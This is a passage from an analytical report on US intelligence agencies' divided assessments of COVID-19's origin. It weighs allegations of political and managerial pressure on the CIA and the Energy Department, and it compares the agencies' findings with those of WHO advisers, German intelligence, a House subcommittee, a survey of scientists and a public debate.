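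This finding is weaker evidence for the scenario than it sounds. The conditions were worth checking because the absence of any one would have made the scenario much less likely. But the Institute had its research programme regardless of how the pandemic began, so the programme shows mainly that such an accident was possible. The first condition is also fairly loose. The Washington Times (2026) quotes it as precursor viruses with "high genetic similarity" to the COVID-19 virus, whereas the agencies later looked for a virus with a match of more than 99 percent and had no indication that the Institute held one.

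Livermore's analysts said they placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: natural emergence, the release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the release of a modified one. If equal weight means equal probability, the two laboratory scenarios together get 67 percent. The analysts therefore favoured none of the three scenarios, yet their judgment implies that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one, which was the comparison the agencies were asked to make. The result also depends on how analysts divide the possibilities. If they had split natural emergence into markets, farms and the wild, and given all five scenarios equal weight, the laboratory share would have been 40 percent.

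In the testimony that Paul and Johnson forwarded, Erdman said the report circulated widely among the agencies and prompted discussion of what counts as a laboratory incident. He said none of the joint products of 2020 included it, and it appeared only in the annex to the classified 2021 study. He believes the community gave the department's laboratories too small a role. But he also said the department had produced other technical papers, some supporting a natural origin, so Livermore's report did not represent the views of all the department's scientists.

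### Agreement that may be thinner than it looks

ODNI's 2023 report did not explain the "different reasons" the Energy Department and the FBI had for reaching the same conclusion. The 2021 assessment suggests that the FBI relied on how risky the Institute's coronavirus work was, while Erdman attributes the department's change of position to information that surfaced in 2022. Congressional staff may not have learned much more from a briefing in mid-2023. An official wrote afterwards that the two agencies "didn’t do a particularly good job explaining their assessments", and that this was true of most such briefings.

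Having different reasons could make the two agencies' agreement stronger or weaker. If two independent arguments each favour a laboratory by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 4 to 1. But if each agency has examined and rejected the other's argument, a policymaker who trusted both agencies' criticisms would accept neither argument and would have no reason left to believe the shared conclusion. The public record does not show which case is closer to the truth, or whether the four unnamed agencies that favour a natural origin rely on the same reasons.

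The National Intelligence Council's position may rest on an office vote in which five of six people favoured a natural origin. Erdman's evidence for the vote was a single email, and he did not say what the sixth person thought. His task force found no other record of how the Council had reached its view, and he objected to managers counting analysts on each side at all. If the sixth person favoured a laboratory origin, the vote would have been tied had two of the others switched sides, and the published tally might then have had four bodies on the natural-origin side instead of five.

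The 2021 assessment lists some reasons for the view shared by the whole natural-origin group, including the Council. But the tally gives a vote among six colleagues the same weight as an entire agency's judgment.

### How many independent opinions?

A count of agencies is most informative if their errors are independent. Agencies that rely on the same reports may all make the same mistake. Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. Suppose that *n* bodies each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the correlation between any two bodies' errors is *r*. The value of *r* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the bodies err together.

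Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance, a measure of the typical squared error, by *n*. When the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance by a smaller number, which is the effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine bodies and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent opinions is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more agencies would barely raise it, because at that correlation it cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.2, the nine bodies would count as about 3.5 independent opinions.

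Nobody has measured the real correlation, and 0.6 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the correlation is well above zero. The agencies read much of the same reporting and met to compare it. The Council planned a further meeting for 23 July 2021 to hear and discuss each agency's position before drafting began. Other emails in ODNI's release show that the Biological Sciences Experts Group, a standing group of scientists with security clearances, was due to review the draft on 9 August. If a widely read report was false or an influential adviser was mistaken, several agencies could have erred in the same direction.

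This correction reduces the significance of both the five bodies that favour a natural origin and the three that favoured a laboratory by January 2025. It cannot turn the 5–3–1 tally into an adjusted score, because the formula is for averages of numerical estimates and the agencies published categories. But it suggests that a lead of two among nine overlapping bodies is weak evidence about the virus's origin.

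Defenders of the current system can reply that separate expertise is useful even when agencies share their evidence, because a virologist and a criminal investigator may find different faults in the same report. In September 2020, for example, several agencies looked at a paper by a virologist who claimed that the virus was made in a Wuhan laboratory. A Livermore scientist wrote that some of the science looked credible "at first blush". A State Department analyst, who had already reviewed a version with a couple of virologists, called it "nonsense". In 2021 the joint assessment found several technical inaccuracies in the virologist's articles. Livermore planned a closer look and had contacted colleagues at Los Alamos, so it may well have found the errors without help, but a second group of readers had already found them.

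Another opinion therefore adds more when its likely mistakes differ from those of the existing opinions. By the same formula, two bodies with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 1.7 independent opinions, slightly more than nine bodies with a correlation of 0.6. In January 2025 the intelligence community was planning a panel of outside experts, according to U.S. Right to Know. That panel could have added more than a tenth agency would, if its members did not rely on the same reports and advisers as the agencies.

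## Did evidence or political pressure change the assessments?

Critics of the first Trump administration say that it pressed the agencies to blame a Wuhan laboratory. Others say that Anthony Fauci and career intelligence officials steered the agencies towards a natural origin. Either accusation could be true of some changes in the assessments but not others, so it is safer to examine each change separately.

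Officials can order analysts to look again, to stop saying they don't know, or to give a particular answer. Asking for another look is an ordinary part of government, but dictating the answer replaces the analysts' judgment with the official's.

Four facts help show whether evidence or political pressure changed an assessment: whether the agency cited new evidence, when the change came, who ordered the review, and whether analysts or their managers altered the text. Each fact helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

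### The main witness and the CIA's reply

Most of the detailed allegations about the CIA come from James Erdman's Senate testimony of 13 May 2026, which Paul and Johnson sent to the agency's director. Erdman had spent a year on the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force that Tulsi Gabbard created in April 2025 and that dissolved in January 2026. He read many internal emails, but he says the CIA refused to hand over other documents. He based several of his most important claims on secondhand accounts from whistleblowers he did not name.

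In the same testimony, Erdman also praised doctors for "curing COVID-19 with cheap well-tested therapeutic alternatives" and called a pandemic exercise held in October 2019 "curiously similar" to later events. These remarks are a reason to doubt his scientific judgment, but not necessarily his account of an email he read. He is most persuasive when he weakens his own case, as when he says that the CIA's eventual choice of a laboratory origin did not rest on significant new information.

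A CIA spokeswoman, Liz Lyons, accused the committee of acting "in bad faith" by subpoenaing Erdman without notifying the agency, according to Fox News' *Top 4 explosive moments from CIA whistleblower's testimony* (2026). *CIA Furious as Active Agent Testifies on Fauci's Enormous Role*, published by The Western Journal, a conservative site, includes more of the statement, in which the agency called the hearing "dishonest political theater" and noted that it had already endorsed a laboratory origin. Neither article includes a CIA response to Erdman's specific claims about 2021 and 2023.

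### Pressure and resistance in 2020

In April 2020, the New York Times reported that senior Trump administration officials had pressed intelligence agencies to look for evidence linking the virus to a Wuhan laboratory. The same day, ODNI announced that the agencies agreed with the scientific consensus that the virus was not man-made. It added that they were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident, and it did not endorse either explanation.

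Some emails that ODNI released in 2026 show how leaders' interest reached analysts. In March 2020, someone in the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that a person at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government, had told policymakers the virus was genetically engineered. The writer had seen no analysis to support this and asked colleagues whether any existed. In September, another official asked about the Chinese virologist's paper because "we're getting questions from our leadership", which prompted the State Department analyst to call it nonsense. Neither writer asked for a particular answer. But the officials who chose these documents were building a case against Fauci, and they had little reason to include evidence of pressure from the first Trump administration.

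Erdman describes resistance to the laboratory hypothesis in the same period. He says the National Intelligence Council was dismissive of early reports from the Defense Department and the FBI. In May 2020, two Defense Intelligence Agency scientists wrote a critique of "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", an influential paper that argued against a laboratory origin, but he says it received little attention. He also read an email in which a senior biosecurity official wrote of the paper that "we have our answer". If the quotation is accurate, the official closed the question too early, but the email is not evidence that anyone had ordered it closed.

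Neither kind of pressure had an obvious effect on the FBI. According to Erdman, it reached its judgment in favour of a laboratory origin in March 2021, two months after the first Trump administration left office. That administration may have encouraged the earlier work, but it could not have ordered the final judgment, which the FBI reached despite the Council's scepticism.

### Fauci's briefing in June 2021

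Fauci had a personal interest in the answer, because the institute he led had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Erdman told senators that the agencies were initially reluctant to favour a laboratory origin because Fauci influenced which scientists they consulted, according to Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials* (2026).

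An official's recap of a briefing on 4 June 2021, which ODNI released, gives a less dramatic account. Intelligence officials spent about 40 minutes briefing Fauci on an article prepared for the President's daily briefing. He recommended a paper describing two viral lineages from two separate markets, which he considered a clear sign of a natural origin. He also suggested contacting a group of American scientists, some of whom the officials were already consulting or planning to consult.

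Some of his other suggestions could have produced evidence for the laboratory hypothesis. He thought analysts needed the details of China's pangolin experiments, and he wanted the medical records and blood cultures of the Wuhan researchers who had reportedly fallen ill. Asking for those records and cultures would have been risky for an adviser who wanted to hide a laboratory infection.

In July, the officer leading the 90-day study wanted to approach the scientists who wrote an article that Fauci had recommended. The agencies had already consulted one of them. A colleague asked whether the Council should take a policymaker's advice on whom to consult, given the strong views on the subject. The study leader replied that Fauci was an expert in this case, not a policymaker, and "probably knows better than most who the real Coronavirus experts are".

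Officials were more careful about letting Fauci judge the draft. When they discussed outside reviewers a few days later, his name had come up more than any other. One official advised against him because he was one of the people the assessment was written for, and many would see a conflict of interest. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they ultimately rejected him.

The emails therefore support the claim that Fauci influenced the choice of experts, but they do not show that those experts changed any agency's conclusion, which ODNI's accusation also depends on. Erdman's own chronology makes such a change less plausible for the CIA, because he says the agency still favoured a laboratory origin on 12 August, almost ten weeks after the briefing. Fauci's presentation had evidently not changed the CIA's conclusion by then, though the scientists he recommended could have influenced it later.

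Senator Rand Paul claimed more broadly in a December 2023 television interview that Fauci had frequently appeared at the CIA without being recorded in its visitor logs. An official who circulated the June 2021 recap in September 2023 thought that the meeting it described had been a video call. This is evidence that the meeting was not a secret visit, but it does not rule out others.

### The CIA's alleged change in August 2021

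According to Erdman, between 12 and 17 August 2021 the CIA went from a judgment that COVID-19 had a laboratory origin to having no consensus. He found nothing in the task force's documents to explain the change.

The 90-day study was due on about 25 August, so the alleged change came roughly one or two weeks before the deadline. The review schedule could explain why it came so late. The cleared scientists of the Biological Sciences Experts Group were to review the draft on 9 August, and the Council hoped that other outside reviewers would read it between 9 and 13 August. The timing is consistent with a reviewer finding a real weakness in the laboratory argument. It is also consistent with reviewers moving the CIA for bad reasons if they had conflicts of interest, as Erdman believes many of the group's scientists did.

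Erdman offers some support for his claim that CIA experts favoured a laboratory origin. He says that some analysts with life-science expertise leaned that way by February 2021, and that a Council official wrote that the CIA would probably choose a laboratory origin if it could reach a judgement. After the study was finished, President Biden reportedly asked a CIA scientist for an opinion, and the scientist answered that all five scientific pillars of the analysis favoured a laboratory.

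But one scientist's opinion does not establish the CIA's position. ODNI said in 2021 that analysts at the undecided agencies disagreed among themselves, which is consistent with some of the CIA's best specialists favouring a laboratory origin. Proving that the CIA reversed its assessment would require the version it had approved before 12 August and the reason it replaced that version. Erdman has produced neither in public, and he says the CIA refused to provide documents that might have explained why its analysts withheld judgement.

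### The CIA's review of 2022–23

There is more evidence that managers intervened in the next review. Erdman says new information surfaced in 2022 and the agencies began to re-examine the virus's origin. Late that year, the CIA's team of ten sent its managers a draft favouring a laboratory origin. According to his whistleblowers, eight members supported that conclusion with low confidence and one with medium confidence.

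The CIA told the Council what it intended to conclude. A day later, a new intelligence report appeared that seemed to contradict the information from earlier in 2022, and the team had to reassess. Specialists told Erdman's group that the report did not contradict the evidence collected since 2020.

A CIA employee seems to have confirmed part of this story but gave a different reason. ODNI lists a September 2024 email summarising a House intelligence committee briefing on the subject. A news article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, quotes the summary of such a briefing that month. According to that summary, the employee, who is unnamed, told Representative Brad Wenstrup that "he made the call to stop the shift to lab". He explained that something, now blacked out, "had come in the day before they were ready to publish".

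The article connects this remark to 2021, but it fits late 2022 better, because Erdman describes a new report that arrived at the last minute then and found no explanation for the earlier change. If the remark concerns 2022, both sides agree that the CIA was about to favour a laboratory origin and that an official stopped it after new information arrived. They disagree about whether the information justified stopping. It could have, because one good report should be able to change a low-confidence judgment.

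Erdman alleges later conduct that is harder to defend. He says that by March 2023 most of the team, including six of its seven technical experts, had reassessed the evidence and still favoured a laboratory origin, but managers without specialist knowledge then changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know the origin of SARS-CoV-2". By his account, two analysts complained to the ombudsman for analytic integrity, who handles concerns about bias and poor practice, and the most senior specialist objected by email and refused to work on the subject again.

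Someone edited the draft at 1:53 am, and the tracked changes did not identify the editor. The hour is weak evidence of political pressure, since people also work late to meet deadlines. The missing name is more troubling because a later reviewer cannot ask the editor why they made the changes.

An email from Morgan Muir, a senior ODNI official, supports Erdman's account of a division at the CIA but not his numbers. In mid-2023, a congressional staffer asked the CIA about a claim that two-thirds of its analysts favoured a laboratory origin and that the other third was holding them back. The CIA briefer said she had never heard this, and neither had the Council official who reported the exchange. Muir replied that everyone knew of "a division over there that can't be bridged", but that he had never heard percentages.

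Erdman also alleges that the CIA retaliated against analysts who favoured a laboratory origin. He says they no longer work as analysts in the centre responsible, while their managers have risen to very senior positions. ODNI has referred several allegations of retaliation to the intelligence community's inspector general, according to NDTV Profit's *Gabbard Drops Bombshell, Claims Fauci Funded Wuhan Research Where COVID Originated* (2026). A referral begins an inquiry but does not establish that the allegations are true.

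### Were analysts paid to change their minds?

In September 2023, House Republicans publicised a whistleblower's claim that the CIA had paid six of the seven analysts on its COVID-19 team to abandon their judgment that the virus came from a laboratory. The CIA denied paying analysts to reach particular conclusions.

Erdman also rejects the bribery claim, telling senators, "There were no bribes," as quoted in LatestLY's *CIA Whistleblower James Erdman Accuses Anthony Fauci of Influencing COVID-19 Origins Probe*. He says analysts who favoured a laboratory origin received $1,500 performance awards. Those analysts had not changed their minds, so the awards cannot have been successful bribes. The original story may have combined two real events, the awards and the managers' rewriting of the conclusion.

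Erdman also says that at least one non-specialist who favoured a natural origin received $6,000, four times as much. One larger award might reflect favouritism, or good work on something else. Erdman recommends examining all the awards for COVID-19 analysis from 2020 to 2024 to see whether they followed a pattern.

### How the Energy Department's change compares

The Energy Department changed its assessment in January 2023. Erdman attributes this to the same new information that the CIA's team had been weighing, so on his account the two agencies reached different conclusions from similar information. The report that stopped the CIA from making the same change had already appeared by then. If the department saw that report, it either found it unpersuasive or had other reasons for favouring a laboratory origin.

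This change is the one most likely to have been caused by evidence, but evidence may not fully explain it. The information remains secret, and the department's emails suggest that its analysts may have favoured a laboratory origin all along. Politicians had also taken an interest. Erdman says that in August 2022 Representative James Comer wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about discrepancies between the 90-day study and the department's explanation of its position. When officials consulted the laboratory that had drafted the explanation, the scientific disagreements grew, and the Council left the department's further justification out of its reply to Congress.

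Republican scrutiny came five months before the department moved toward the view many Republicans favoured. Comer's letter may have pushed the department toward that view, or it may only have forced officials to state a disagreement they had blurred. Anyone who treats the Council's omission as evidence of bias should also ask whether congressional attention affected the department.

Congress also put pressure on individuals. In September 2021, members of the House intelligence committee berated a Council official who refused to name the outside experts the agencies had consulted. One told the official "shame on you", and several said they would no longer defend the intelligence community. In July 2023, the official learned that staffers had advised against sending the official to briefings involving Wenstrup. Nothing in these emails suggests that this treatment changed an assessment, but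 it taught officials that an unwelcome briefing could have personal consequences.

### The CIA is told to choose

The CIA's shift to favoring a laboratory origin, which became public in January 2025, is the clearest example of leaders pressing analysts to decide. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jake Sullivan ordered the review near the end of the Biden administration and that William Burns, then the CIA's director, told analysts to reach a more decisive conclusion. Erdman's whistleblowers say senior managers told the team to choose between a natural origin and a laboratory incident.

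*CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the agency relied on fresh analyses of the virus's spread, its scientific properties and the conditions in China's virology laboratories, rather than on new intelligence. Analysts can properly change their minds by reinterpreting old evidence, but an agency's answer can also change because it was ordered to choose one, even if nobody there has changed their mind.

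Suppose an agency names an origin only if its analysts consider it at least 60 percent likely. They put a laboratory origin at 56 percent, so the agency reports that it is undecided. If the director then orders it to name the more probable explanation, it reports a laboratory origin, although the analysts' estimate hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but such an order would fit the CIA's low confidence and its statement that both explanations remained plausible.

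An order to choose an explanation does not determine which one analysts choose. If Erdman is right that most of the CIA's specialists already favoured a laboratory origin in 2022 and 2023, they would probably have chosen it whoever won the 2024 election. His account of the earlier dispute makes it less likely that politics dictated their answer in 2024.

Erdman dates the change to November 2024, the month Donald Trump won the election. Trump had said in 2021 that he was about 95 percent sure the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory, so managers may still have anticipated what the next administration wanted to hear. Paul instead suspects the outgoing administration. He told the May 2026 hearing that its officials wanted to leave office claiming that there was nothing more to find, and he called the assessment a "cleanup operation". No public document establishes either motive.

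In 2023, before he became CIA director, John Ratcliffe called a laboratory leak "the only theory supported by science, intelligence, and common sense". Shortly after taking office in January 2025, he told Breitbart News that getting the CIA "off the sidelines" was a "Day 1 thing for me". The CIA denied that he or the new administration had changed the assessment. The Council's memo of 17 January supports the denial, because it recorded the CIA's new position six days before he took office.

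Ratcliffe controlled the release. A director who favored the natural-origin explanation might have kept the same low-confidence judgment secret, so politics could have affected what the public learned without changing the analysts' assessment.

### How the White House restated the findings

Administration officials soon described the agencies' findings as much firmer than they were. In late January 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth". In mid-April, two government websites that had provided information about COVID-19 and free tests began redirecting visitors to a White House page on the pandemic's "true origins". In May, the President's budget request proposed cutting nearly $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health and, in explaining the cut, said that a laboratory origin "is now confirmed by several intelligence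 agencies".

FactCheck.org collected these statements in *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* and pointed out that no agency had confirmed the virus's origin. When asked to justify the administration's certainty, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that several intelligence assessments had "substantiated" a laboratory leak. Those assessments were made with low or moderate confidence, and he did not mention the agencies that favoured a natural origin.

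The web page did not rely mainly on intelligence. Its five numbered arguments match, almost word for word, an official's summary of the House pandemic subcommittee's December 2024 report. One concerned the sick Wuhan researchers, but ODNI had already found that their illnesses supported neither hypothesis. Another was that the virus had a biological feature "not found in nature". FactCheck.org says this presumably meant the furin cleavage site, a short sequence that helps the virus enter cells, and that more distantly related coronaviruses also have such sites.

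In its statement about Erdman's hearing in May 2026, the CIA said that the virus "most likely originated from a lab leak." The passages quoted left out its low confidence in that finding and its view that a natural origin remained plausible. The agency was defending itself against a charge of hiding the laboratory hypothesis, so it had an incentive to sound certain.

### Gabbard's release of June 2026

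Gabbard went further on 18 June 2026, her last day as Director of National Intelligence. In *Press Releases 2026* (2026), ODNI accused Fauci of working with "politicized career leadership" to manipulate assessments and of lying to Congress. It also said that the Wuhan research he had funded was now widely viewed as the source of an accidental leak. FactCheck.org had already reported that the experiments the National Institutes of Health funded used viruses too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it.

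The Washington Times reports that ODNI also alleged a "self-serving circular reporting loop". In this account, Fauci and his chosen experts shaped intelligence assessments, and officials then cited those assessments as a scientific consensus against a laboratory leak. The July 2021 emails support the first step, since the study leader wanted to consult people Fauci had recommended. The claim that officials then cited a consensus fits the published record badly, because the resulting assessment showed that the agencies were divided.

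U.S. Right to Know found that ODNI's press release claimed more than the documents appeared to show, and Çebi Demir (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the documents.

The perjury accusation depends on an exchange at a June 2024 hearing, when members asked Fauci whether he had discussed viral research with agencies such as the FBI and CIA. He eventually answered, "Not to my knowledge about COVID," according to LatestLY's *Tulsi Gabbard Releases Declassified COVID-19 Documents Alleging Anthony Fauci Lab-Leak Cover-Up* (2026). The recap of the June 2021 briefing appears to contradict that answer as quoted. But to show that he lied, a prosecutor would also have to prove that he remembered the briefing and understood the question to cover it.

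Fauci did not immediately respond to the release. He has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers or covering up the virus's origin. He says a natural origin and a lab leak are both plausible, and that the evidence leans towards a natural origin but is inconclusive.

Gabbard's release could itself put pressure on the agencies. After it, analysts at the four unnamed agencies that favoured a natural origin knew that the official overseeing their joint work considered the matter settled. If Fauci's stated preference could influence analysts in 2021, Gabbard's could do the same in 2026. No agency has publicly changed its position since the release.

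### Applying the tests

The four tests give different results for the four changes that people dispute most.

| Change | New evidence cited? | Timing | Who ordered the review? | Who changed the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA to undecided, August 2021 (alleged) | None known | Just after the planned outside reviews | President Biden | Unknown |
| CIA stays undecided, 2022–23 | Yes, but Erdman's sources dispute its meaning | A day after the Council learned of the draft | Not public | Managers, according to Erdman |
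| Energy Department to laboratory, January 2023 | Yes, according to Erdman | Five months after Comer's letter | Not public | Unknown |
| CIA to laboratory, 2024–25 | No | Around or after the election, before Ratcliffe took office | Sullivan and Burns | Analysts, after managers told them to choose |

The results support evidence as the explanation most strongly in the Energy Department's case, and managerial intervention most strongly in the CIA's review of 2022–23. Both readings rely heavily on Erdman. The CIA employee's reported remark to Wenstrup strengthens the reading of the CIA's review because it suggests that an official did stop a planned change, though it also offers a possible justification for stopping it.

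When the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot determine whether pressure changed an assessment by checking for new evidence. A manager can cite a weak report as a pretext, and outsiders cannot tell it from a strong one. A change without new evidence does not prove pressure either, because analysts may notice something they had overlooked in old material.

The timing of a change in an agency's assessment is a poor guide to whether political pressure caused it, because almost any change between 2020 and 2026 would have fallen near an election, a hearing or a congressional letter. Timing is most useful for ruling people out as the cause. For example, the January 2025 memo shows that the CIA changed its view before Ratcliffe arrived.

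Biden officials ordered the CIA's final review, which reached the conclusion that Trump's appointee preferred. That makes it less likely that the review simply followed partisan instructions, but it doesn't reveal what answer those officials wanted. Sullivan and Burns could have had their own reasons for wanting the question closed.

Comparing analysts' views with their managers' decisions can also mislead, although it is the most tempting test. Managers are responsible for an agency's judgment and sometimes ought to overrule a majority, for instance when most of the team has relied on one doubtful source. Erdman objects to managers counting analysts on each side, yet his strongest argument about 2023 is that six out of seven experts disagreed with the conclusion. His complaint would be stronger if the managers had given no scientific reason for the change, but the public record does not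 show what reason they gave.

Three sets of records could settle much of this: the report that arrived in late 2022, the successive drafts with their editors' names, and the ombudsman's response to the two complaints. Erdman testified that when the task force closed, its COVID-19 work passed to the National Intelligence Council, one of the bodies he accuses of a cover-up.

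## Have other expert bodies and intelligence assessments divided in the same way?

Like the US intelligence agencies, other groups that have assessed COVID-19's origin disagree with one another. They include German intelligence, a House subcommittee, scientists advising the World Health Organization (WHO) and the judges of a $100,000 debate. They disagree partly because they saw different evidence and partly because different people chose them.

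### The WHO's advisers

In 2021 the WHO's director-general set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, an international group of 27 scientists. It met 52 times before reporting in June 2025 (WHO press release, 2025). WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concludes that the weight of the available evidence suggests a natural origin, though the group could not say when, where or how the first infection happened. The members found samples from the Huanan market most persuasive. Some stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of animals that can catch it. The animals may have infected people there, but the samples do not show that the animals were infected.

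The group worked mainly from peer-reviewed papers and had no access to raw data. China withheld more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients and refused requests to audit the Wuhan laboratories and interview their staff. The US government also did not share the data behind its intelligence reports.

The missing records make the group's conclusion hard to interpret. Scientists have published a great deal about bats, markets and viral genomes, but China has withheld the records that would contain the best evidence for or against a laboratory accident. A natural origin could therefore have the most support in the available data partly because those records are missing. The group said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident.

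The WHO expert group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that its members did not reach a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the WHO to leave their names off the report, and a Brazilian member resigned two weeks before publication. The report does not explain why, but it does record that Maria Guzman, a Cuban member who signed it, disagreed with evaluating a laboratory incident at all. In February 2026, the remaining 23 of the original 27 members restated their finding in *COVID's origins*, a comment in Nature.

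The group's work could not replace a review of the secret intelligence. The group had not seen the CIA's 2025 assessment, and it wrongly said that all the agencies in the 2021 assessment agreed the virus was "not genetically engineered", when two of them had thought there was too little evidence to judge.

China's government, which controls most of the missing evidence, has given a third answer. It said in an April 2025 white paper that the virus had reached China on refrigerated or frozen products from abroad, and that the work of tracing its origins in China was finished. The WHO's advisers found no evidence that the virus had arrived on such products, and they rejected the claim that the work in China was finished.

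### German intelligence

In 2020, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, estimated an 80 to 90 percent chance that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had accidentally released the virus, according to a joint newspaper investigation summarised by Reuters in *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The BND drew on public data and a secret operation code-named Saaremaa. It had indications of numerous safety violations at the Institute and of experiments that made viruses more transmissible to humans.

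Even the number is uncertain. The Bundestag's *Laborursprung des SARS-CoV-2-Virus*, a parliamentary paper on a question from the right-wing AfD party, cites press reports that give a range of 80 to 95 percent. According to the paper, Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had commissioned the inquiry.

The German estimate was more than four years old when it became news in March 2025, less than two months after the CIA announced its own position. It was therefore not a new finding, and it could not have taken account of the later research on the market samples. At first, the BND's officers judged their own evidence. From December 2024, according to German press reports, the government asked outside experts to examine the findings. They included Christian Drosten, a virologist who also belonged to the WHO's group, and Lars Schaade, the head of Germany's public health institute. But when the WHO itself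 asked for the data, the German government replied that the report was still in preparation. In April 2025 Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected a newspaper publisher's request to make the BND say when it had informed the chancellery of its findings and whether they were classified (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025, *Federal Administrative Court*).

### Two reports from one subcommittee

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic consisted of politicians chosen by party leaders, with Republicans in the majority. It held 25 hearings and meetings, conducted more than 30 interviews and reviewed over a million pages. In a press release, *FINAL REPORT* (2024), the majority said that the virus most likely emerged from a laboratory in Wuhan and that members had "confirmed the most likely origin". The full report, *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), is more modest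 and presents this finding in a chapter headed "The Unknown Origins of COVID-19".

The Washington Times (2024) reports that the members adopted the report by voice vote, so there is no count of who supported it. Democrats on the subcommittee, who had taken part in the same investigation, wrote their own report, which The Independent quotes as concluding that "both pathways remain plausible and we are more or less where we started."

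The million pages are less decisive than they sound, because the subcommittee was also investigating school closures, fraud and vaccine policy. The WHO's advisers found no new data on the virus's origin in either report. They also disagreed with the Republican majority's argument that every case of COVID-19 descended from a single introduction into humans. The advisers thought the genetic evidence pointed to two. A single introduction could have happened under either hypothesis. Two introductions would be easier to explain if several infected animals had reached the market, although supporters of a laboratory origin reply that one lineage could have mutated into the other while spreading unnoticed among people.

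### A survey of scientists

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of scientists for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. According to Medical Brief, the idea came from John Halstead, a political philosopher who was making a documentary on the subject. The team invited 1,138 people, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and divided the sample between six regions according to their scientific output. It excluded countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, to protect participants from retaliation. The team did not give respondents a common set of evidence, so they relied on what they already knew.

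The team received 168 usable responses from 47 countries. On average, respondents gave a natural origin a 77 percent chance and a research accident 21 percent. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90 percent, because a minority gave it very low odds. About one in five put the chance of a non-natural origin at 50 percent or more. Virologists favoured a natural origin somewhat more than epidemiologists did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

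The response rate was 15 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* suggested that a better headline would be that 85 percent of experts were unwilling to answer. The complaint is fair, but about 136 of the 168 respondents (81 percent) put the probability of a natural origin above 50 percent. That would be a minority view among everyone invited only if fewer than 45 percent of the 970 non-respondents shared it. Non-respondents could differ that much, but nobody has shown that they do.

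### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to apply Bayes' theorem to disputed questions. After Rootclaim's analysis favoured a laboratory origin, he bet $100,000 that he could defend the finding against Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the two men advertised on a forum and agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

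The judges saw only public evidence, but unlike the survey's respondents, they heard each side question the other. The debaters argued over three long sessions about the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to combine the evidence. Both judges decided in favor of a natural origin.

Wilf accepted the result but disagreed with the judges' reasoning. He had avoided extreme odds to allow for the chance that his own model was wrong, while Miller had not. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf argues that whenever the judges could not decide between the sides, they settled on something like an average, which favoured whoever had used the more extreme odds.

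Two pieces of evidence from the debate show how this could happen. Miller argued that a pandemic from a laboratory had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market. Wilf thought the market was negligible evidence, with odds of about 1 to 1. A judge who took the geometric mean of these estimates would get odds of 100 to 1 for a natural origin. Wilf put the virus's furin cleavage site at only 20 to 1 for a laboratory origin. Averaging that in the same way with 1 to 1, or no evidence at all, would give about 4.5 to 1. Together the two items would favour a natural origin by about 22 to 1, even though the judge had averaged both men's estimates in the same way.

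The judges say they did not decide this way. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, and he doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Wilf's objection is still a useful warning about any panel that averages numbers from people who differ in how cautious they are.

Before the debate, Miller estimated an 80 percent chance that a fair judge would side with him, so he put his chance of losing both votes at 20 percent squared, or 4 percent. That calculation assumes the judges' errors were independent, but both judges watched the same debate. The debate also influenced forecasters at Good Judgment, who estimated a 75 percent chance of a natural origin and listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting. Their estimate is therefore not fully independent support for the verdict.

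If ODNI had handed the question to one of these bodies, the answer would have depended largely on which one it chose. The German service would have said a laboratory, the debate judges would have said an animal, and the two parties in the House would have disagreed. The groups that relied mainly on published science leaned towards a natural origin. The US agencies had secret evidence and still disagreed, so this pattern doesn't show that secret evidence points to a laboratory.

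### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The agencies had split over other subjects long before COVID-19. Their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes recorded a dispute about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges and saw them as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes probably had another purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets.

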